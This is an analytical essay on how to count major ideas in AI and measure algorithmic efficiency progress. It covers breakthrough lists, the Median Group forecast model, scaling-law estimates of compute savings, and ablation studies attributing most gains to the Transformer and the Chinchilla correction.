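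In Morris's view, the change each time was a new source of data, from labelled images for AlexNet to automatic checkers for o1. Researchers then rushed to collect the rest of the data from each source and to find ways of getting more out of it. He thinks the methods were replaceable. Without AlexNet, another network might have handled ImageNet, and without the Transformer, the field might have settled for LSTMs. As evidence, he cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival design, the state-space model, in hundreds of ways. It ended up performing about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. He concludes that a given dataset limits what any method can learn from it.

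That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since two designs can perform equally well and both be far from the limit. The dates are a bigger problem for Morris's argument. ImageNet was available for three years before AlexNet, the web was more than 20 years old when GPT appeared, and compilers are older still. Of the four sources, only the human judgments behind InstructGPT were new. Something else must explain why the other three became useful when they did, and the obvious candidates are methods and computing power. Morris himself writes that Transformers "unlocked" the web, which implies that the method mattered a good deal. Experiments that vary data and methods separately are a better test of his argument than the history is.

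Other counts depend just as much on the definition. Forbus, writing for the OECD, counts three AI revolutions in progress, one of which is deep learning. He requires a radical improvement in capabilities that is already widely used and brings significant benefits, which rules out laboratory results. BenchCouncil's *AI100* lists 100 achievements, but its length was fixed by the "top 100" format and doesn't measure how many good ideas there were. In the online discussion *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, one reader named two big ideas, reverse-mode automatic differentiation (the general form of backpropagation) and computing on GPUs. Others named systems such as Deep Blue and GPT-2, and someone wanted to merge the entries for AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

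### The Median Group's model

The most ambitious count came from the Median Group, a research group that in 2018 published a list of major technical insights in the history of AI. The forum post *More Insight Timelines* notes that the list goes back to China's Han dynasty, which ended in 220. An insight, for the Median Group, is a fundamental advance that allows more capability without more resources. The group also built an interactive model that turns the list into a forecast, and a review of AI forecasts by Epoch AI describes how it works:

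1. List the insights that are at least as significant as the LSTM, with their dates.
2. Plot the running total and fit a straight line to the years since 1945. The slope, r, is the number of insights per year.
3. Guess p, the fraction of the insights needed for general AI that people have already found. The user can enter a probability for each possible value or choose a ready-made curve, the Pareto distribution.
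4. Turn each value of p into a waiting time. If people have found n insights, the total needed is n/p, so n/p − n remain. At r per year, they will take (n/r) × (1 − p)/p years.
5. Weight each waiting time by the probability of that value of p, and add up the chance of arrival by each future year.

If we assume for simplicity that the line starts from zero in 1945, n/r is the 73 years from 1945 to 2018. A user who thinks people have found 90% of the insights gets a wait of 8 years, one who says half gets 73, and one who says 10% gets 657. Splitting every insight into ten smaller ones would raise both n and r tenfold and leave the forecast unchanged. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on what counts as one insight, but the list also contributes little to it beyond a time scale of about 73 years. The rest depends on the user's guess about what share of the insights people have found.

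Nobody has a good basis for that guess. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* (2025) argues that current systems lack something important that its author can't identify. It compares AI to the film show at an annual computer-graphics conference in the 1980s and 1990s. Each year's films added something, such as shadows or hair that moved properly, and the previous year's films looked crude only after that. The essay also suggests that the human brain reflects hundreds of millions of design decisions optimized by evolution, far more than anyone has put into a language model. If general AI needed an equivalent for each of those decisions, p would be close to zero. But many of them may be unnecessary, because developers can train a model on vastly more data than a child ever sees.

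Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median date after the year 3000. A simple calculation gives nearly the same figures. It assumes that each doubling of the list has a 16% chance of completing it, and that the first doubling takes 73 years, the second 146, and so on. The chances are then about 4%, 9% and 17%, and the median is around the year 3100. In this calculation, the forecast is so late because each doubling takes twice as long as the last and probably won't complete the list.

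Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how much they trusted five such models. The Median Group's model got an average weight of 3%, and two people gave it zero. The review's main doubt is about the straight line, which is too optimistic if researchers found the easiest insights first and too pessimistic if growing investment in research speeds up discovery. The same staff gave a weight of 50% to a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford enough training compute, using the brain and evolution as guides to how much is enough. In her model, the chance by 2050 is 47%.

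Much of the gap between 8% and 47% comes from disagreement about whether general AI needs more insights like those on the list. In its model, the Median Group assumes that it does, so the model's late dates aren't evidence that progress depends on new ideas.

### A rate from Morris's list

Morris doesn't calculate a rate, but his four breakthroughs between 2012 and 2024 come to one every three years.

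Four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, however. If breakthroughs arrive at random with a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.09 to 10.24 breakthroughs in 12 years, or from about one every eleven years to almost one a year.

The estimate of one every three years is also too high, because the window opens with AlexNet and so is certain to contain at least one breakthrough. Leaving AlexNet out gives three events in 12 years, or one every four years, with an interval from one every 19 years to one every 16 months. Starting in 1997, when the LSTM appeared, would lower the rate further, to about one every seven years, or about one every five if the LSTM is counted.

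Four events are also too few to show whether breakthroughs are speeding up. Two fall in the first half of the period and two in the second, which is consistent with the true rate having risen or fallen about 14-fold between the halves. The gaps between them, of five, five and two years, therefore don't establish acceleration. A quiet spell would be equally hard to interpret, because at an average of one breakthrough every three years, there is a 51% chance of none in any given two years.

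All this assumes Morris's dates, some of which are debatable. If human feedback dates from Christiano's work in 2017 and reasoning training from Zelikman's in 2022, the dates are 2012, 2017, 2017 and 2022, and the apparent acceleration disappears.

### One idea or ten

Lee's and Morris's lists cover much of the same history, but Lee counts one breakthrough in 70 years and Morris counts four in 12. Their rates differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly because Morris counts parts of deep learning separately and starts in 2012.

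The choice of threshold matters just as much. Before naming the four breakthroughs, Morris lists some recent research he considers notable: FlashAttention in 2022, speculative decoding (a way to make a trained model produce text faster) in 2023, the training method Muon in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. That is one a year, three times the rate of his main list. He says he cherry-picked these examples, so the rate itself means little, but it shows how quickly the count grows when the threshold is lower.

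Ideas below Morris's bar can also produce large gains together. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model at the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, three techniques helped make it the best open pretrained model of its time, with a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. One compresses what attention has to store about earlier tokens, another improves the mixture-of-experts design, and the third trains the model to predict several tokens ahead. None of them is on Morris's list. If they accounted for the whole tenfold difference in equal shares, each would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2. That estimate is probably too high, because the two models also differed in their data and in many other choices. Still, a list of only the famous ideas will leave out gains of this size.

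*More Insight Timelines* suggests adding judgments of relative importance to such lists. Weights would help, because splitting an idea in two would divide its weight between the parts and leave the total unchanged. But someone would have to choose the weights with little theory to base them on. David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that deep learning was like building bridges before physics. In his analogy, one person's bridge falls down until he adds pillars, pillars become popular, and then someone comes up with arches. Without the physics to calculate how much load each part carries, whether pillars and arches count as one idea or two is a matter of taste.

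### Hindsight and late recognition

People who list the major ideas today do so with hindsight. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, with only an input and an output layer, could perform only very basic functions, and most researchers gave up on neural networks. Someone making a list in 1970 might have counted the perceptron, the best-known such network, as a dead end. It now appears among the big discoveries in the online discussion above. It is just as easy to overrate a new idea. A list from the autumn of 2017 could well have included Hinton's capsule networks and left out the Transformer.

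The Median Group's threshold, that an insight be as significant as the LSTM, is hard to apply to recent work. The LSTM was published in 1997 but had its largest effect from about 2015, so a judge in 1998 would probably have left it off the list. The forecasting site Metaculus nevertheless ran a question on whether the number of insights would keep growing linearly in 2019. Answering it properly requires judging, soon after the end of 2019, which of that year's papers are as significant as the LSTM.

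Because people take time to recognize important ideas, any list of them will be less complete for recent years. Suppose that important ideas appear at a constant rate and take five years on average to be recognized. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, a list made today would contain about 91% of the important ideas from 10 to 15 years ago but only 37% of those from the last five years. The rate of discovery would appear to have fallen by 60% even though it was constant.

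Publicity works against this effect by putting recent ideas on lists before anyone knows how much they matter. Morris had some doubts about reasoning, the latest entry on his own list. In the same essay, he mentions that language models had scored only 5% on a recent mathematics olympiad, which he took as a sign that some announcements about their abilities might have been overblown. He kept the entry, and later results in mathematics have supported that choice. But nobody has measured how long recognition takes or how often publicity misleads, so it isn't possible to correct a list for either.

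### Simultaneous discovery

The Poisson calculation also assumes that breakthroughs arrive independently and at a steady rate. Near-simultaneous discoveries, such as backpropagation by Rumelhart and Werbos, or highway networks and ResNet, are a reason to doubt this. Another possible example is speculative decoding, which researchers at Google and at DeepMind both developed, Morris believes at about the same time. But DeepMind belongs to Google, so the teams may not have been fully independent.

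Repeated discovery can show how replaceable each discoverer was. Let μ be the average number of groups that would find a given idea on their own within, say, a year, and suppose that this number also follows a Poisson distribution. Among the ideas that anyone finds, the share that two or more groups find is

(1 − e^−μ − μe^−μ) / (1 − e^−μ)

The share of major ideas with two or more independent discoverers is about 5% when μ is 0.1, 42% when μ is 1 and 84% when μ is 3. If that share were close to half, μ would be around 1, and a typical idea would have had a 63% chance of being found by someone else within the year anyway.

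Three well-known pairs aren't enough to establish such a share, which would require checking every idea on a complete list for a second discoverer. Relying on famous pairs could overstate the share, since they are famous partly because people fought over the credit. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a group that sees its idea published by others usually drops its own version, and nobody hears about it. Still, the pairs fit the history of several ideas that researchers found soon after better hardware created the need for them.

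If ideas arrive when conditions allow, they will tend to come in bursts, because a new chip or a new kind of model makes several possible at once. The uncertainty about the next decade is then wider than the Poisson interval of one to eleven years between breakthroughs. A low rate in the past would also reflect how much computing power researchers had and how many of them were looking, more than how many ideas remain.

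## Efficiency trends estimated from published models

Researchers can estimate efficiency trends without deciding what counts as an idea. Some track the compute needed to reach a particular score over time, and others fit a scaling law that includes the date. Most of their estimates show software becoming several times more efficient each year, with very wide error margins.

### Following a fixed score

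In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it takes to match AlexNet. They trained later image networks, mostly from public code, until each had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet pictures. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same years.

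That fairly regular trend comes from five networks. GoogLeNet cut AlexNet's compute by a factor of 4.3, MobileNet by 11, the two versions of ShuffleNet by 21 and 25, and EfficientNet by 44. On a logarithmic scale, GoogLeNet accounts for 39% of the gain. Hernandez and Brown credit the entire gain to five ideas: leaving out many of the connections, rescaling the values inside the network during training (batch normalization), residual connections, letting a computer search for good designs, and choosing the right size of network for the target. However, they ran only a few ablations and mostly relied on what each network's inventors credited.

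The factor of 44 depends on small choices in training. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing its final accuracy. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30.

A more serious limitation is that the measurement starts only when someone first reaches the score, so it leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown think such ideas probably matter more than the later efficiency gains. They guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing method to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. Measuring progress at a fixed score therefore tends to miss the kind of idea that appears on lists of breakthroughs.

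### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The second method uses models of many sizes and scores at once. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied it to image networks and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, then applied it to text. Their formula extends the usual scaling law:

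L = E + A / (N · e^(at))^α + B / (D · e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the time in years since a reference date. The constants a and b are the rates at which better software makes each parameter and each token more effective. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. In effect, the fit compares how much the loss falls over time with how much it falls with size. If the loss falls as much in a year at fixed compute as it would from tripling the compute, software progress is threefold a year.

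Ho and colleagues used data on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with results on three standard collections of text. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 months. An earlier version of the paper gave 5 to 14 months, which is why both intervals are cited.

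The often-quoted gain of 22,000-fold comes from extrapolating the central estimate over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues say their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, and they warn against taking the extrapolation at face value. It is also extremely sensitive to the halving time. A halving every 2 months would give a gain of about 18 million billion-fold, which is not credible. A halving every 22 months would give a gain of only 30-fold, which is credible and could come from one or two good ideas.

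### The Transformer's share, and the years after it

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a term that lets Transformers have a lower loss than other networks with the same number of parameters, amount of training data and date. The published version finds that the Transformer lowers the reducible loss by 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, this small reduction corresponds to a 9.6-fold compute-equivalent gain (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or about 23% of all software progress since 2014 on a logarithmic scale. The earlier version estimated a 7.2-fold gain, or about 20% of progress. Both versions describe the gain as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

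Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a much larger gain, 60-fold, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but neither version of Ho and colleagues' paper contains that estimate. It probably comes from a 61-fold gain that both versions cite from Hernandez and Brown, who compared the 2017 Transformer with a 2014 translation system. Researchers added attention to recurrent networks between those dates, so the 61-fold gain is not due to the Transformer alone. Against Google's 2016 translation system, which already used attention, Hernandez and Brown found a 9-fold gain, close to the published estimate of 9.6.

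The 23% share is less certain than the 9.6-fold gain because it also depends on the total gain. If software efficiency had improved only 30-fold since 2014, a 9.6-fold gain would be two thirds of the improvement on a log scale. The estimate of the Transformer's effect is therefore compatible both with the Transformer dominating the period and with it being one idea among many. With the added term, the Transformer's estimated advantage is also nearly the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this based on experiments.

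If the Transformer had been a rare breakthrough, progress might have slowed once everyone had adopted it. Ho and colleagues tested for a slowdown by allowing the rate of progress to differ before and after the start of a chosen year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was always faster after the cutoff, but usually only slightly. The difference was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff, and there are few data from before 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence that progress sped up or slowed down, and that their test could easily have missed a modest change.

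Software's estimated share of the improvement shrank over time. Between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM, better use of data accounts for about 44% of the gain in performance. Between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3, it accounts for 7%, and larger models and more data account for the rest. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the most likely reason is faster growth in compute, while software improved at a roughly constant rate. The shrinking share is therefore poor evidence that researchers were running out of ideas.

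### Newer estimates

Most later estimates are higher. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the language-model study with Besiroglu, collected the main ones, including a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. His best guess, counting post-training as well as pretraining, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

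The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Based on a weighted average of the slopes, the compute needed to reach a given score fell 57-fold a year. Based on the median, it fell 16-fold.

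| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, following fixed scores | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Anson Ho's overall guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | |
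| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | |
| Scher's overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Scher's slopes range from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another, partly because a few inefficient models can set a trend line's starting point. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. That gap reflects Grok 3's inefficiency rather than a week of progress. A reader objected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for the whole result, so Scher removed both. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable.

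The larger problem is that "catch-up" includes distillation, in which developers train smaller models on the output of a strong model that already exists. Anson Ho's review gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match old results without necessarily making new ones possible. Scher accepts this distinction and says the estimate measures how quickly followers can catch up. The estimate is relevant to how fast dangerous capabilities spread, but it shouldn't be used to forecast how fast the best models will improve.

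Recent models also look more efficient to train because they use extra computation when they run. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it did so by reasoning at length, and it cost more to run because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token.

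The price of running a model on a whole test depends on the number of tokens it uses as well as the price per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the two for tests of science, mathematics and programming. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Earlier estimates, based on the price per token, ranged from a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year.

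Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. After they also removed the fall in hardware prices, a fall of about threefold a year remained. This reflects efficiency in running models, which may differ from efficiency in training them, but it makes the highest training estimates look less plausible. They also found that running the best available models got 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

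### Uneven software across laboratories

Most of these estimates share a weakness that more data would not fix. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the time-term method assumes that software quality depends only on the date, so that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. In fact, some laboratories have better methods than others, and what they know affects how much compute and data they choose to use.

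The resulting error can go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates software progress. If good methods instead let a laboratory succeed with less data, the fit overestimates software progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

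Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of time divided by β, so a value nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If we applied that correction to the whole trend, the halving time would rise from 8 months to 6 years, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold. Anson Ho called the objection potentially devastating to his own paper.

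A correction that large is probably wrong, though. Whitfill offers it only as a first pass, and some of the gap in β has a more ordinary explanation. Ho and colleagues' preferred fit leaves out E, the loss that no training removes. This makes the loss look less responsive to both data and time, in the same proportion. The rate of progress comes from the ratio between the two, so it would be about right even though β was too low.

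A direct comparison also suggests faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho estimates from such comparisons that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. If the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved only every six years, five years of progress would have helped less than doubling the compute.

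### Reasoning models in the trend

The arrival of reasoning models is the clearest case of a single idea showing up in these measurements. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successor, o1. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against pretraining compute and read off the compute corresponding to o1's score. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several pairs of models and tests, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

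A tenfold gain would equal about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate, similar to the gain from the Transformer. Ho and Berg compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, so each would account for roughly a factor of three. They had little data and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no improvement. The gains were negligible on a test of creative writing and on a test of identifying where a photograph was taken.

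Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether reasoning models also changed the pace of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: a general index, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models can complete half the time. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, fitted all three best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

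The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration. It included only a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training.

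The initial jump looks like the effect of a key idea. The steeper slope is more ambiguous, because these measures track capability over time without adjusting for compute, and laboratories were also using more compute for reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. The slope could look the same whether one idea gave them a productive new way to use compute or a stream of further ideas followed it.

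### Why a smooth trend fits few ideas or many

A 22,000-fold gain could come from about 148 improvements of 7% each, or from four ideas that each gave a 12-fold gain. Even four jumps that large could be hard to see, because laboratories adopt ideas over several years and their results are noisy. The time-term formula also has one constant rate of improvement, so it would show steady progress even if all the gains had come in two bursts.

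Averaging across many problems also hides jumps in progress. Hernandez and Brown describe software for a class of optimization problems that doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute this steadiness partly to the benchmark, which combined 1,892 problems of varying difficulty. A large improvement on a few of the problems barely changes the total. AI indexes that combine many tests can smooth out progress in the same way.

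A single idea that helps more at larger scale can also look like steady progress. If its compute-equivalent gain rises with the square root of compute, and developers use four times as much compute each year, the measured gain will double every year. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the 22,000-fold gain arose roughly this way.

This has less effect on estimates that follow a fixed score. Once developers have used a method to reach a given score, its advantage at that score is fixed, so any further fall in compute must come from something else. Scher's lines kept falling after 2023, so something kept improving, but it could as easily have been distillation or better data as new methods.

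Anson Ho doubts that new methods alone could account for the estimated pace. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it should have been about a million times more efficient. Yet both are Transformers, and the known differences between their designs seem far too small to explain such a large gain. He thinks better data played an important part, as did methods whose benefits grow with scale, though he isn't sure the two together explain the whole gain.

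## Experiments that remove individual ideas

Finding out which methods produced the gains requires training models with and without them. Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models on a small budget, with final experiments that took three days on eight graphics processors. They found that most of the methods developers adopted after the Transformer save little compute. The Transformer's savings grow with the size of the training run, and they attribute most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 to this effect.

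### Ablations on a small Transformer

Each experiment replaced one component of a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters with an older version and retuned the learning rate. It then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change from older to newer component | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
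| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler normalization formula, RMSNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05-fold |

Normalization keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. The optimizer turns the error signals from backpropagation into parameter updates. Position encodings give the attention mechanism each token's position, and the activation function is the nonlinear step inside a layer. Every change in the table saves less than half the compute, and most save far less. Excluding the optimizer, moving the normalization step accounts for about half of the total savings on a logarithmic scale.

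Gundlach and colleagues then reversed the changes to the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern model would have been 3.55 times as efficient as this older-style Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. This overlap between the gains reduced the total gain, including the switch from an LSTM, from 21.7-fold to 7.9-fold.

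Their explanation is that components work best with others from the same period. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts weren't designed for it. Swapping in the old engine would therefore overestimate how much engines have improved, and doing the same with the brakes or the gearbox would overestimate their improvement too.

However, how much the gains overlap depends on how they are measured. The figures of 1.33 for the four newer changes together and 7.9 for the whole step from LSTM to modern Transformer come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7 and 5.9 instead. The original switch to the Transformer accounts for about 86% of the logarithmic gain at this scale on the fitted curves, but only about 44% on the individual runs. Small experiments alone therefore can't show whether one idea dominated.

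### Gains that grow with compute

The ablations account for a total gain of 7.9 times, far below the estimated 22,000. Other researchers estimate that components missing from the ablations, such as mixture-of-experts models, add less than another factor of ten. Either most of the estimated gain never happened or it appears only in larger training runs.

To test the second possibility, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern and older-style Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. They trained all three kinds of model on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward.

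The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Small differences in the exponent greatly change the compute needed. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM, 2,400 times with the older Transformer and 1,700 times with the modern one.

A difference in exponents makes the compute-equivalent gain grow. Suppose the reducible loss is a · C^(−α) for an old method and b · C^(−β) for a new one. If the old method trains with compute C, the new method matches it with an amount C′ that satisfies

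b · C′^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the gain:

C / C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale and the improvement is called scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the gain rises with compute and the improvement is called scale-dependent. For example, with α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the power is 0.2, so raising compute 100,000-fold multiplies the gain by 100,000^0.2 = 10 without any new idea.

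Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of leading models grew 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, compute rises 100,000-fold in eight years. Anyone measuring efficiency against the old method would record software progress of about 33% in each of those years.

The gain from the formula also depends on which model's compute C refers to. On the fitted curves, an older-style Transformer needs about 220 times less compute to match an LSTM that uses 10²² FLOP, while an LSTM needs about 1,300 times more compute to match a Transformer that uses 10²² FLOP. The second figure is larger because the LSTM has to reach a lower loss, where the gap between the methods is wider. The published total for 2023 follows the second convention, so it describes how much compute an LSTM would have needed to match a 2023 Transformer.

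### The Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent change is the 2022 correction to OpenAI's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect without training any models. They assumed that DeepMind's fitted formula for the loss is right:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

They then substituted the parameter count N and token count D that each recipe recommends for a given amount of compute, and calculated how much compute the corrected recipe needs to match the old recipe's loss.

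For 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's recipe gives a model with about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion training tokens. The corrected recipe gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.12 for the first model and 2.00 for the second. The corrected recipe would reach the first model's loss with 7.3 times less compute.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two recipes give nearly the same model size, and the gain is almost exactly 1. It rises to about 1.8 at 10²¹ and 3.4 at 10²². Below 10¹⁹ the recipes diverge again, because Kaplan's gives models that are too small. The mistake therefore did almost no harm at the scale of many experiments and wasted much compute only in larger training runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that it lasted two years because finding it took a large set of expensive runs, and there was little to gain from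 looking until training runs grew.

It is debatable whether the correction counts as an idea. It fits the definition of a key idea, since it changed how well training scales. But it also undid the effect of bad advice from 2020, so a laboratory that had never followed that advice would have gained less from the correction.

### The total for 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP on the trend they use.

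| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The last factor combines roughly 2 for mixture-of-experts models, taken from other papers, and 1.3 for the smaller changes after allowing for overlap. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction therefore account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If we treat the Chinchilla correction as fixing a mistake, the Transformer with properly divided compute accounts for all 88%.

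The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, from 2025, put the total at 6,930-fold, and the abstract on the website of the 2026 ICML machine learning conference still gives that figure. The later version halves the total, but this hardly affects the shares, since the two scale-dependent changes already made up close to 90% in the first version. The gap to the statistical estimate of 22,000 widens from about threefold to 6.5-fold. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements could explain the gap, but the statistical estimate could also be too high, so we can't conclude much from the gap's size.

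The result also affects how to interpret Ho and colleagues' estimate that the Transformer brought a roughly tenfold gain, which hardly varied with scale. If the Transformer's real advantage grew with model size, much of the later increase would have been included in their time trend instead of their estimate for the Transformer.

### Why the rate depends on the baseline

When gains vary with scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with the same design but more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, it stays the same, assuming mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain, so the rate of progress is zero.

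Both baselines are valid. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much developers gained by switching to Transformers, and the comparison with ordinary Transformers shows whether they have found any improvements since. If software efficiency tripled each year relative to LSTMs, that would not show whether developers had improved on the ordinary Transformer.

The measured gain in efficiency also depends on the amount of compute used for the comparison. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, calculates the difference using the first version's numbers. With the rising compute of leading models, the total gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only 155-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the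 switch to the Transformer, so even the 13-month doubling time is a poor guide to the pace of new ideas.

### How far the extrapolation holds

The 352-fold figure depends almost entirely on extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP of LSTM training, the fitted advantage of the modern Transformer rises from about 7-fold to about 14-fold. To match an older-style Transformer with a 2023 compute budget, an LSTM would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fitted line has to hold for another eight orders of magnitude. In the review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho finds the result persuasive enough to take seriously but objects that the importance of scale might change at larger scales.

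Within the tested range, the uncertainty in each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, but this doesn't include systematic errors, such as those from a badly tuned LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues therefore varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total estimated gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it throughout that range, so the finding that the gain is concentrated in a few changes is much more robust than the estimate of its size.

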